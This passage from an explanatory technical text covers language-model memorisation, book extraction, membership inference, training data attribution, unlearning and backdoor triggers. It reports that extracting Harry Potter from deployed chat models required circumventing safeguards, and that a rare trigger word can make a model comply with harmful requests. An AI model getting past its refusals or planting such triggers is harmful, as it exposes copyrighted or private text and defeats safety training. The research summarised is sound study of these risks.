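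As the number of training sequences grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million weights, each stored in 16 bits. Using 32 bits per weight raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits held no training data. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the sequences.

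Two studies applied the same idea to other set-ups. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to memorise random labels for four-token inputs. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained LoRA's small corrections, called adapters, on the same kind of random sequences as before.

| Study | What training changed | Bits per trained weight |
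|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | All weights, from scratch | About 3.6 |
| Song and Ye | All weights of a two-layer transformer | About 0.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | All weights of a small pretrained model | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Adapters on the same small model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Tan and colleagues | Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models | 2.0 to 2.5 |

The low figure from Song and Ye is consistent with the others because their architecture and training differed, and each of their examples contained one label to store instead of 64 tokens. Capacity therefore depends on the whole set-up.

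Tan and colleagues also found that adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on the attention layers, with almost the same number of weights. They measured 14 to 34 per cent less storage after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. Even at 2 bits per weight, a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data. Developers often publish such adapters separately from the model, sometimes after training them on private records.

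### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on web text with duplicates removed. As the dataset grew, memorisation increased until the model was full. With still more text, memorisation fell, and the model relied more on patterns that many passages share. Loss on unseen text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and dropped quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. One theory they mention is that a model without room for each passage has to reuse information across passages, which produces general rules.

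A model does not always have to fill its memory before it learns a general rule. Song and Ye trained models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some models learned the rule at once even though they had enough capacity to memorise every training example. To explain this, the team measured how long each model took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorise the same amount of random information. Small models usually learned the rule faster than they could memorise. Large ones memorised first and learned the rule later, a pattern researchers call grokking.

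In these experiments, the time needed for memorisation depended on f, the information in the dataset divided by the model's capacity:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f} \text{ passes through the data}$$

A model takes about 37 passes to memorise a dataset that fills a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorise one that fills half. At least for small models on one arithmetic task, what a model memorises depends on how quickly it memorises as well as on its capacity.

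### Why the average misleads

A common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, this leaves 3.6/20 = 0.18 bits per token. Many developers use far more text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. The earlier estimate of about one bit per token for Kimi K2 counted all 16 bits of every weight. Counting only 3.6 bits per weight lowers it to 0.23.

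A model that can store an average of only 0.18 bits per training token can still store some passages word for word, because it does not have to spread its capacity evenly. For comparison, recording which of two equally likely words came next takes a full bit. Suppose a model with 1 billion weights can store 3.6 billion bits and is trained on 20 billion tokens, which gives the average of 0.18. If general patterns leave 4 bits of uncertainty per token, storing a 100-token passage word for word takes 400 bits. The model could then store 9 million such passages, or 4.5 per cent of the training text, with no capacity left for the details of the rest.

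Assuming 4 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs 400,000 bits, which is only about one part in 630,000 of the capacity of a model with 70 billion weights. A low average is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model has memorised a particular book.

### Repeated, rare and late examples

Repetition has the clearest effect on what the weights retain. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter on questions about invented personnel records and planted 36 random eight-digit numbers among the answers. Each number contains 26.4 bits of information. Training made three passes over the data, so the model saw each number three times for every copy in the dataset.

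| Appearances in the dataset | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Typical chance of giving the right number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 89 million |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 3.9 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

The last column converts the average count of missing bits into a probability. After one appearance, the adapter had stored a measurable trace of the number, but asking for the number would almost never have revealed it. After 16 appearances, a few attempts would often have been enough to extract it.

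What the adapter stores also depends on the type of training. When it was trained with reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, it stored none of the planted numbers, because the model never generated one and so none could be rewarded. It did store something about answers that the model often produced by itself. On a task of adding three-digit numbers, both methods reached about the same accuracy, but supervised fine-tuning stored roughly 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and reinforcement learning stored about 57.

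Unusual wording also makes memorisation more likely. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on deduplicated web text, the passages with the rarest words were the most memorised. The dataset was mostly English, but 17 of the 20 most memorised sequences contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew text. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token. Passages that are hard to predict produce large gradients, and if their tokens are unusual, few other examples change the weights for those tokens.

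A rare fact stated in ordinary words has no such advantage, because its words and grammar occur in many other examples. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested language models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights, and larger models could answer questions about more obscure subjects. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that a fact such as the year an institution was founded can't be worked out from other knowledge. Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, and better training methods do not reduce that number.

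Late examples have an advantage as well, because fewer updates follow them, though Bordt and colleagues found spaced repetition more effective.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that models would be less accurate if training learned the patterns and discarded the individual cases. He considers classifiers and starts from the observation that real data contain a few common types of case and many rare ones, so even a large dataset will include many types only once.

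Suppose a classifier learns to identify birds from 10,000 photographs, and 2,000 of them each show a species that appears in no other photograph. If each of these species makes up one in 10,000 of the photographs people submit later, together they make up 20 per cent. A classifier that ignores one-off examples has to guess on that 20 per cent, while one that stores the label of each one-off photograph has a chance of recognising the species again.

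Some one-off examples are mislabelled, or show something that will never occur again, and memorising them doesn't help. The training procedure can't distinguish them from the useful ones, since each type appears only once in the training data. In the simplest version of Feldman's model, each one-off example that the classifier gets wrong adds, on average, the expected future frequency of its type to the error rate. When the tail is long, these small increases add up to a large one.

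The argument depends on how rare the one-off types are. If they would practically never return, a classifier could ignore them with almost no loss of accuracy. Morris and colleagues point out that the argument is also about labels. The bird classifier has to remember which species a photograph shows, but it does not need to redraw the photograph. Brown and colleagues showed in 2021 that some learning tasks require a model to memorise even irrelevant details of its examples. Neither result implies that a language model has to store whole novels to write good English.

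### Books in open-weight models

Researchers have been extracting training text from language models since at least 2021. The standard test gives the model 50 tokens of a training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Recent studies calculate the probability of that continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole continuation is only about 0.5 per cent, so a low probability can still be strong evidence of memorisation.

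Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this test to 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training. They tested overlapping passages throughout each book and counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

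The extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.6 per cent on random passages from Books3, but rates for individual books varied widely. The next table covers three models trained on Books3 and gives the percentage of each book covered by passages that the model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 0.4 |
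| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 0.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Llama 3.1 70B could generate a nearly exact copy of a Harry Potter book when given only the book's opening words, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. But most of the models tested memorised little or nothing of most of the books.

Popularity probably explains part of the difference between books, because people copy and quote famous books all over the web. It cannot explain why Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist* while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4 and 6 per cent. Each generation of Llama also tended to memorise more of particular books than the one before. Choices during training evidently matter, but researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others.

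Guessing cannot account for the results on the memorised novels. Cooper and colleagues tested this with books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. For one book that they examined closely, it could reproduce only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. Guessing did explain the completions in the deduplicated experiments of Morris and colleagues once the dataset was large enough, because the models then completed training passages no more often than unseen ones.

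The exact-match test also misses many passages that a model has memorised but may reproduce with a small change, such as a different comma or word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, developed a method that adds up the probabilities of many near-copies. With this method, the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, rose from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. Some passages had no chance of appearing word for word but a more than 85 per cent chance of appearing in nearly the same form.

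### Books in deployed models

Companies train their chat assistants to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and many also filter the output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems with 13 books in August and September 2025. It counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, which makes coincidental matches very unlikely.

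In the most successful runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8 per cent, Grok 3 70.3 per cent and GPT-4.1 4.0 per cent. Extraction required circumventing the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models, but not those of the other two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced almost all of three other books, two of which are out of copyright. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less of the text.

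These percentages do not rank the four models by how much they memorised. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each system and reported single runs, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but the text may still be in the weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of a large Llama model and concluded that post-training hides memorised book text without removing it.

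### Membership inference

Membership inference, a simpler task than extraction, tests whether a text was in the training data. The basic method computes the model's loss on the text and classifies it as training data if the loss is below a chosen threshold, since training lowers the loss on the examples it uses. This can detect traces too weak for extraction. In some of the experiments by Morris and colleagues, membership inference scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, although the team could not extract any passages.

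For most pretraining text, however, the trace is too small to detect from the loss. If the model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens spread its capacity evenly, a 64-token passage would get about 0.12 bits, enough to raise its probability by roughly 9 per cent. Passages differ in probability by far more than that because some are easier to predict, so a low loss may only mean that a text is ordinary.

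Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the score from model capacity and dataset size, then checked it on larger models. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, it predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 for datasets of 19, 77 and 171 million examples. The measured scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. At 100 or more training tokens per weight, which they describe as typical of current language models, the formula predicts a score of 0.5.

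The prediction covers this simple loss test and an average passage in deduplicated data. A text that the model saw many times, or one full of rare words, can still stand out. Long extracted passages are much stronger evidence that a text was in the training data, since a model is extremely unlikely to produce them by chance. A text may well have been in the training data even if the loss test fails to detect it.

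## Tracing behaviour to training examples and removing their effect

When a model reproduces a long passage from its training data, the output can be traced to a particular text, but most behaviour does not repeat any one training example. A developer whose model gives bad medical advice may want to know which examples caused it. Someone whose records were in the training data may want their effect removed. Both need to know how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without certain examples.

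### The model without the example

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the outputs. Researchers call the difference the leave-one-out effect. In the two-weight model, training on A and then B gave a score of 0.12 for a harmful request without the rare word. Training on B alone gives weights of (0.5, 0.5) and a score of 0.5, so leaving out A raises the score by 0.38.

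The step on A lowered that score by 0.5. The two numbers differ because training on A also changed the later step on B. It moved the model further from B's label, so B's gradient was larger and partly cancelled A's effect.

Measuring every example this way takes one training run per example, which would mean 2.3 million fine-tuning runs for Olmo 3 Think. The new runs must use the same starting weights and the same order of examples, or the models will differ for reasons unrelated to the missing example. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that most methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. To predict how one particular model would have differed, a developer has to hold all the randomness in training fixed.

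### Influence functions

Training data attribution means estimating these effects without retraining for each example. One of the main tools is the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted from robust statistics. The derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that training has reached weights at which the gradient of the average loss L is zero.
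2. Add ε times the loss of example i to the objective. The best weights move to θ(ε), where ∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ_i(θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. With H as the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, the result is H(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ_i = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i.
4. Each of the N examples has a weight of 1/N in the average, so leaving one out corresponds to ε = −1/N. By the chain rule, the loss on a query q then changes by

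$$\Delta \ell_q \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla \ell_q^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

A positive result means that removing the example would raise the loss on the query, so the example helped. Some papers reverse the sign because they measure the effect of giving the example more weight.

The inverse curvature H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the weights. In a valley with curvature s, an extra slope g moves the lowest point by g/s. A slope of 0.1 moves it by 0.02 if the curvature is 5, and by 2 if the curvature is 0.05. An example with a rare feature can therefore have a large influence, because few other examples constrain the weights for that feature.

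We can check the estimate's accuracy on a model with a single weight w and a loss of ½(w − x)² for each value x. For the values 2, 4 and 9, the best w is their mean, 5, and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that leaving out the 9 would lower w by 4/3, to 3.67, but the correct new w is 3, the mean of 2 and 4. With N values, the estimate is (N − 1)/N of the true change, so it is nearly exact when N is in the millions.

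The error can remain large for groups of examples. Leaving out half of the values changes w by twice as much as the formula predicts. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) describe this problem in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* and add a second-order correction, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

Neural networks also violate the assumptions behind the derivation. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note that developers rarely train until the gradient is zero and that the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. The standard fixes make H invertible but move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. Leaving out single examples can also miss the effect of a group. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may change little, while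 removing both may erase the fact from the model.

The matrix H is also far too large to store. For a model with 1 billion weights it has 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it by calculating only its products with vectors. Methods for language models use rougher approximations:

- **Gradient similarity** leaves out the curvature and compares the two gradients directly.
- **TrackStar** estimates the curvature from products of compressed gradients.
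- **K-FAC** approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices.

All three still need a gradient for every candidate training example. At 16 bits per number, one gradient of a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so storing the gradients of 2.3 million examples would take about 32 million gigabytes.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the storage needed by keeping a layer's gradient as two factors. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a 512-token example, the factors contain 4.2 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full gradient. The software ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion weights using four graphics processors. Each run covered only 512 training sequences, so the tests don't show whether attribution works with very large datasets.

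### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the weights at the end of training. TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up how much the query's loss changed whenever the example was in use. By the first-order formula, a step on example i at time t lowers the query's loss by about

$$\eta_t\, \nabla \ell_q(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

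Summing this over every use of the example would require the weights from every step. In practice, TracIn uses a few saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and often only some of the layers. It needs no curvature matrix, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using selected checkpoints may make it less accurate. The ideal version also assumes plain SGD with one example per batch, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic.

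Even with every checkpoint, TracIn leaves out the way an example changes later gradients. A method called SGD-influence includes it. In the form given by Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, leaving an example out of the update at step t changes the query's final loss by

$$\Delta \ell_q \approx \eta_t\, \nabla \ell_q(\theta_T)^{\top} \left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

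The factors in the formula apply from right to left. Without the example, the weights after step t would differ by η_t∇ℓ_i. At each later step k, this difference changes the batch gradient by H_k times the difference, so the update multiplies the difference by I − η_kH_k, where I is the identity matrix. The query's gradient then converts the final difference in weights into a change in loss.

In the two-weight model, leaving out A initially changes the weights by (0.5, 0). Every entry of B's curvature matrix is 0.235 at that point in training, so the step on B changes this difference to (0.38, −0.12). Adding it to the final weights gives (0.505, 0.505), very close to the weights that training without A actually produces, (0.5, 0.5).

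Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, backpropagates through the whole training run. It multiplies each training example's loss by a number, which is 1 if the example is included and 0 if it is left out. The run is then one long calculation from these multipliers to the query's loss. The backward pass finds the slope of the query's loss with respect to every multiplier at once, and adding up the slopes for a group of examples predicts the effect of removing them. This also works with Adam, because the calculation includes Adam's running averages.

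These slopes are useful only if they don't change wildly when the multipliers change a little. Many standard training procedures fail this condition, though developers can often adjust them to meet it.

| Method | What it stores or recomputes |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | The final weights, an approximate curvature, and each example's gradient at the final weights |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and each example's gradient at every checkpoint |
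| SGD-influence | The batches, learning rates, gradients and approximate curvature along the run |
| MAGIC | The weights and the optimiser's running averages at every step, and a new backward pass through training for each query |

### Predicting the effect of retraining

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 per cent of the training examples, retrained the model, and compared its losses with MAGIC's predictions. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored 0.25. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than random guessing. The first-order approximation can therefore work very well when only a small part of the data changes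 and the developer can replay the run exactly.

In a harder test, Deng and colleagues left one example out of a single update, continued training with the same batches, and checked whether attribution methods could rank examples by the resulting change in loss. They compared SGD-influence with a version that follows AdamW's actual updates. The distinction matters because, under AdamW, removing an example also changes how far the remaining gradients move the weights.

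| Model | Learning rate | Correlation with the AdamW version | Correlation with SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small network for handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
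| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Most of the error that remained after correcting for the optimiser came from using a linear approximation for each update. This error grows with the learning rate and builds up over the steps after an example, so examples near the end of training are easier to trace. Pretraining runs are far longer than these experiments, so accurately tracing an early pretraining example is even less likely.

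### What high scores pick out

Nobody can check a ranking of pretraining examples by removing them one at a time. Sindlinger and colleagues instead removed whole categories, training small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then tested whether influence functions gave high scores to the removed sentences, using sentence pairs that only the model trained on all the data got right. Each training sentence's score was its influence on the correct sentence in a pair minus its influence on the incorrect one.

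| What the model learned | Example | Top 10 results containing it, best method |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
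| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | A city and its country | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | A city and its country | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found sentences with the right reflexive pronoun every time, matched the best method on word order in questions, and did worse on the rest. BM25 takes little compute and gives attribution methods a baseline to beat, although a keyword match does not show that a sentence affected the model.

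Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself" because it also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun.

High scores for facts more often came from a feature that only accompanies the fact. For the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten results contained only one of the two relevant names, such as "Paris" without "France", and 19 per cent contained both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were also common. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high scores to their scaling of all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

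The model may still have learned the answer from some of these sentences. The Wikipedia model answered correctly for roughly 660 of the facts that its training text supported. The team then removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and every sentence that mentioned either name unless that name was too common, and retrained the model. It still answered correctly for roughly 400 of these facts. This suggests that a model can often answer correctly without the sentences that state the fact, although the model could sometimes guess from the listed answers and the filter missed some alternative names.

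Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used loss gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Rankings based on gradients were almost uncorrelated with rankings based on embeddings.

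The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for pairs of methods that used the same kind of information. High accuracy does not show that two methods agree, because the test fits a separate coefficient for each query and the coefficient can be negative. Two methods with exactly opposite rankings would therefore predict each other perfectly. The researchers did not retrain models to find out which method was right.

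Shared wording can raise the score of an irrelevant example. In the instruction data that Schoenegger and Roth examined, BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient methods have a similar problem if the query is a single answer, because its gradient reflects the exact words as well as the behaviour of interest. They replace the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of an internal feature that represents a trait such as "evil". On four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models substantially less misaligned. A simpler version that only measures the feature's activation on each example took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds.

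Another approach takes a training step on the query and measures how the loss on each training example changes. To first order, this change equals the change in the query's loss from a step on that example, because both depend on the dot product of the same two gradients. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of the model towards its own generated text and another away from it, then ranks training examples by the difference between the two copies' losses on them. It therefore doesn't need a separate gradient for each example. When a small model of literary text was retrained without the top-ranked passages, its loss on the generated text rose more than when the passages were chosen by any of three other methods, but the test covered only four generated texts.

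### Deleting, doubling and rewriting influential examples

An accurate ranking would help developers most if changing the top examples reliably changed the model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They tried to change abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples, then deleted them, doubled their weight in training or rewrote their answers. All versions of a given model started from the same weights and saw the examples in the same order, and the researchers used randomly selected examples as a comparison.

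Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting their answers worked much better. Replacing the answers with abstentions made the model abstain more often, and replacing them with direct answers made it abstain less often. Both changes were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

The same team repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, for a model with 7 billion weights. A higher score means a safer model, and the unmodified model scored 0.841.

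| Change to the selected examples | Examples with the highest scores for refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Choosing examples by influence helped more in some tests than in others. On another set of harmful prompts, rewriting answers to discourage refusal lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334 when the examples were chosen by influence and to 0.346 when they were chosen at random. Encouraging refusal also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

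Deletion probably has so little effect because the remaining 97.5 per cent of the data contains other examples that teach the same behaviour. Rewriting an example adds a new gradient that points in a different direction. An influence score can therefore identify a good example to rewrite even if removing it would achieve little.

### Why subtracting a gradient does not remove an example

Suppose a developer had recorded every example's gradient and wanted to remove A from the two-weight model. Reversing A's update adds (0.5, 0) to the final weights and gives (0.62, 0.62). A model trained on B alone has weights of (0.5, 0.5). The results differ because A also changed B's update, and reversing A's update doesn't undo that change.

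In a long training run, this happens at every step after the model first trains on the example. The factors I − η_kH_k in the formula for SGD-influence describe these later effects to first order. Including them corrected most of the error in the two-weight model, but Deng and colleagues' results show how much accuracy such corrections can lose in real networks. Most developers also keep only the combined gradient of each batch, if they keep gradients at all.

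Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines exact unlearning to mean that training on an example and then unlearning it produces the same distribution of models as never training on it. Inspecting the finished weights is not enough to verify this, since different datasets can lead to the same weights. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, does not meet the definition because it still allows some effect.

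### Exact unlearning by partial retraining

Retraining from scratch without the example satisfies the definition. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called SISA, which organises the training data so that each example affects only part of the system:

1. The developer divides the data into separate shards and trains one model on each.
2. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice.
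3. To answer a query, the system combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.
4. To remove an example, the developer takes the affected model back to the weights saved before the example's slice and retrains from there without the example.

If 1 million examples are split into 20 shards of 50 slices each, each shard has 50,000 examples and each slice has 1,000. Removing an example from slice 30 of one shard leaves the other 19 models unchanged, and the affected model keeps what it learned from its first 29 slices.

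The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because they affect more of the shards. The table gives the team's results with 20 shards and 50 slices. The third column is the expected number of affected shards if the requests are random.

| Task | Removal requests | Shards affected | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer purchases | 8 | About 7 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
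| House numbers in photographs | 18 | About 12 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | About 17 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

Accuracy fell sharply on ImageNet because each model saw only a twentieth of the data for a difficult task. Starting from a model trained on other data made the drop much smaller, but SISA cannot remove the effect of that other data unless the first model's developer also used SISA. Language models would face the same problem, since their abilities depend on a very large body of shared text. Developers who already know which data they don't want can filter them out before training.

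### Approximate unlearning and the return of forgotten information

Approximate unlearning changes the finished weights without retraining. Gradient ascent reverses the usual update to raise the loss on the examples to be forgotten. Negative preference optimisation treats the answers in those examples as rejected answers in a form of preference training. A simpler method fine-tunes the model to reply that it does not know. All of these can stop the model from giving the old answer, but it may still retain the information behind that answer.

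Suppose a model's score for a secret answer is a × g, where a stores the secret and g is a weight that many other answers also use. At first a = 2 and g = 1, so the score is 2. Unlearning could reduce the score to 0 by lowering g to 0. A model that had never trained on the secret might also score 0, but with a = 0 and g = 1. If further training on other topics leaves g at 1 in both models, the first model's score returns to 2, while the second's stays at 0.

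Researchers look for this difference by fine-tuning a model after unlearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) did this with a Llama 2 model on TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark. After unlearning with any of the three methods described above, the model quickly recovered the forgotten answers when it trained on them again. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but did not match a model retrained without those answers. The comparison with a retrained model is needed because any model would eventually learn the answers by training on them.

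Stronger evidence comes from further training that leaves out the forgotten answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that an unlearned model can recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that does not contain it, and identifies shared sentence structure as the main cause. In earlier work by Deeb and Roger, fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts restored others. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) proposes giving a retrained model the same fine-tuning as the unlearned one, so that any extra recovery in the unlearned model must come from information it had kept. The paper applies this test to models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, rather than to language models.

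Measurements inside language models also suggest that much of the information remains after unlearning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal activations before and after unlearning. For most of the five languages tested, the activations barely changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and differed sharply only in the later ones, near the output. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly changes how the model turns its internal representation into words.

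*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the tangent kernel to offer a possible explanation for why unlearned answers can return. Unlearning lowers the probability of the old answer but may leave intact the structure that earlier training created. If the kernel links new, harmless examples to that structure, training on them can raise the old answer's probability again. The explanation covers only knowledge acquired during fine-tuning, because the paper's assumptions about the kernel do not hold for pretraining.

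## Why the update rule cannot recognise a malicious example

Removing an example's effect after training is difficult, so developers would rather keep malicious examples from affecting the model at all. However, the update rule cannot recognise them. An example's contribution to an update depends on its input, its target, the current weights and any factor that scales its loss, such as the mask m in fine-tuning or the advantage A in reinforcement learning. The optimiser also uses the learning rate and, in Adam's case, running averages of earlier gradients. None of these quantities represents who wrote the example, where the developer found it or what its author wanted to achieve.

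If an example states its purpose, those words affect the update like any other part of the input, as the mention of a security class did in Betley and colleagues' control experiment. But an attacker can write the same words, so a stated purpose is weak evidence of the real one. Developers can exclude a source they distrust or lower its loss weight, but they have to make that decision outside the update rule.

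### A trigger or an authorisation code

Example B in the two-weight model is a harmful request that contains the rare word, x = (1, 1), labelled "comply". With both weights at 0, the probability of complying is 0.5, so the gradient is

$$(0.5 - 1)\,(1, 1) = (-0.5,\ -0.5)$$

With a learning rate of 1, one step raises the probability of complying with B to 0.731.

Suppose the rare word is a trigger, and an attacker slipped B into the training data so that anyone who knows the word can get help with harmful requests. Suppose instead that the word is an authorisation code for a security company's staff, who need the model to write attacks to test their clients' systems. In that case the developer labelled B "comply" on purpose.

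The input, the label and the starting weights are the same in both stories, so the gradient is too. If training repeats A and B for long enough, w₁ becomes negative and w₂ grows large enough to outweigh it. The model then refuses harmful requests unless they contain the word, and whether this is a backdoor or an access control depends only on what the developer wanted.

### Triggers that resemble ordinary features

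Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from the features that the data already contain. They define a feature as any property that an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears in a picture, and a trigger fits this definition. Careful inspection of the data might reveal the conspicuous triggers used in many experiments, such as a red square in a photograph, but they argue that this does not hold for triggers in general.

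In one ImageNet experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. Each altered picture still showed a cat, so its label was correct, yet the trained model was more likely to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. In a second experiment, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could still make an ordinary classifier answer "tennis ball", because of the way ImageNet's own pictures of tennis balls look.

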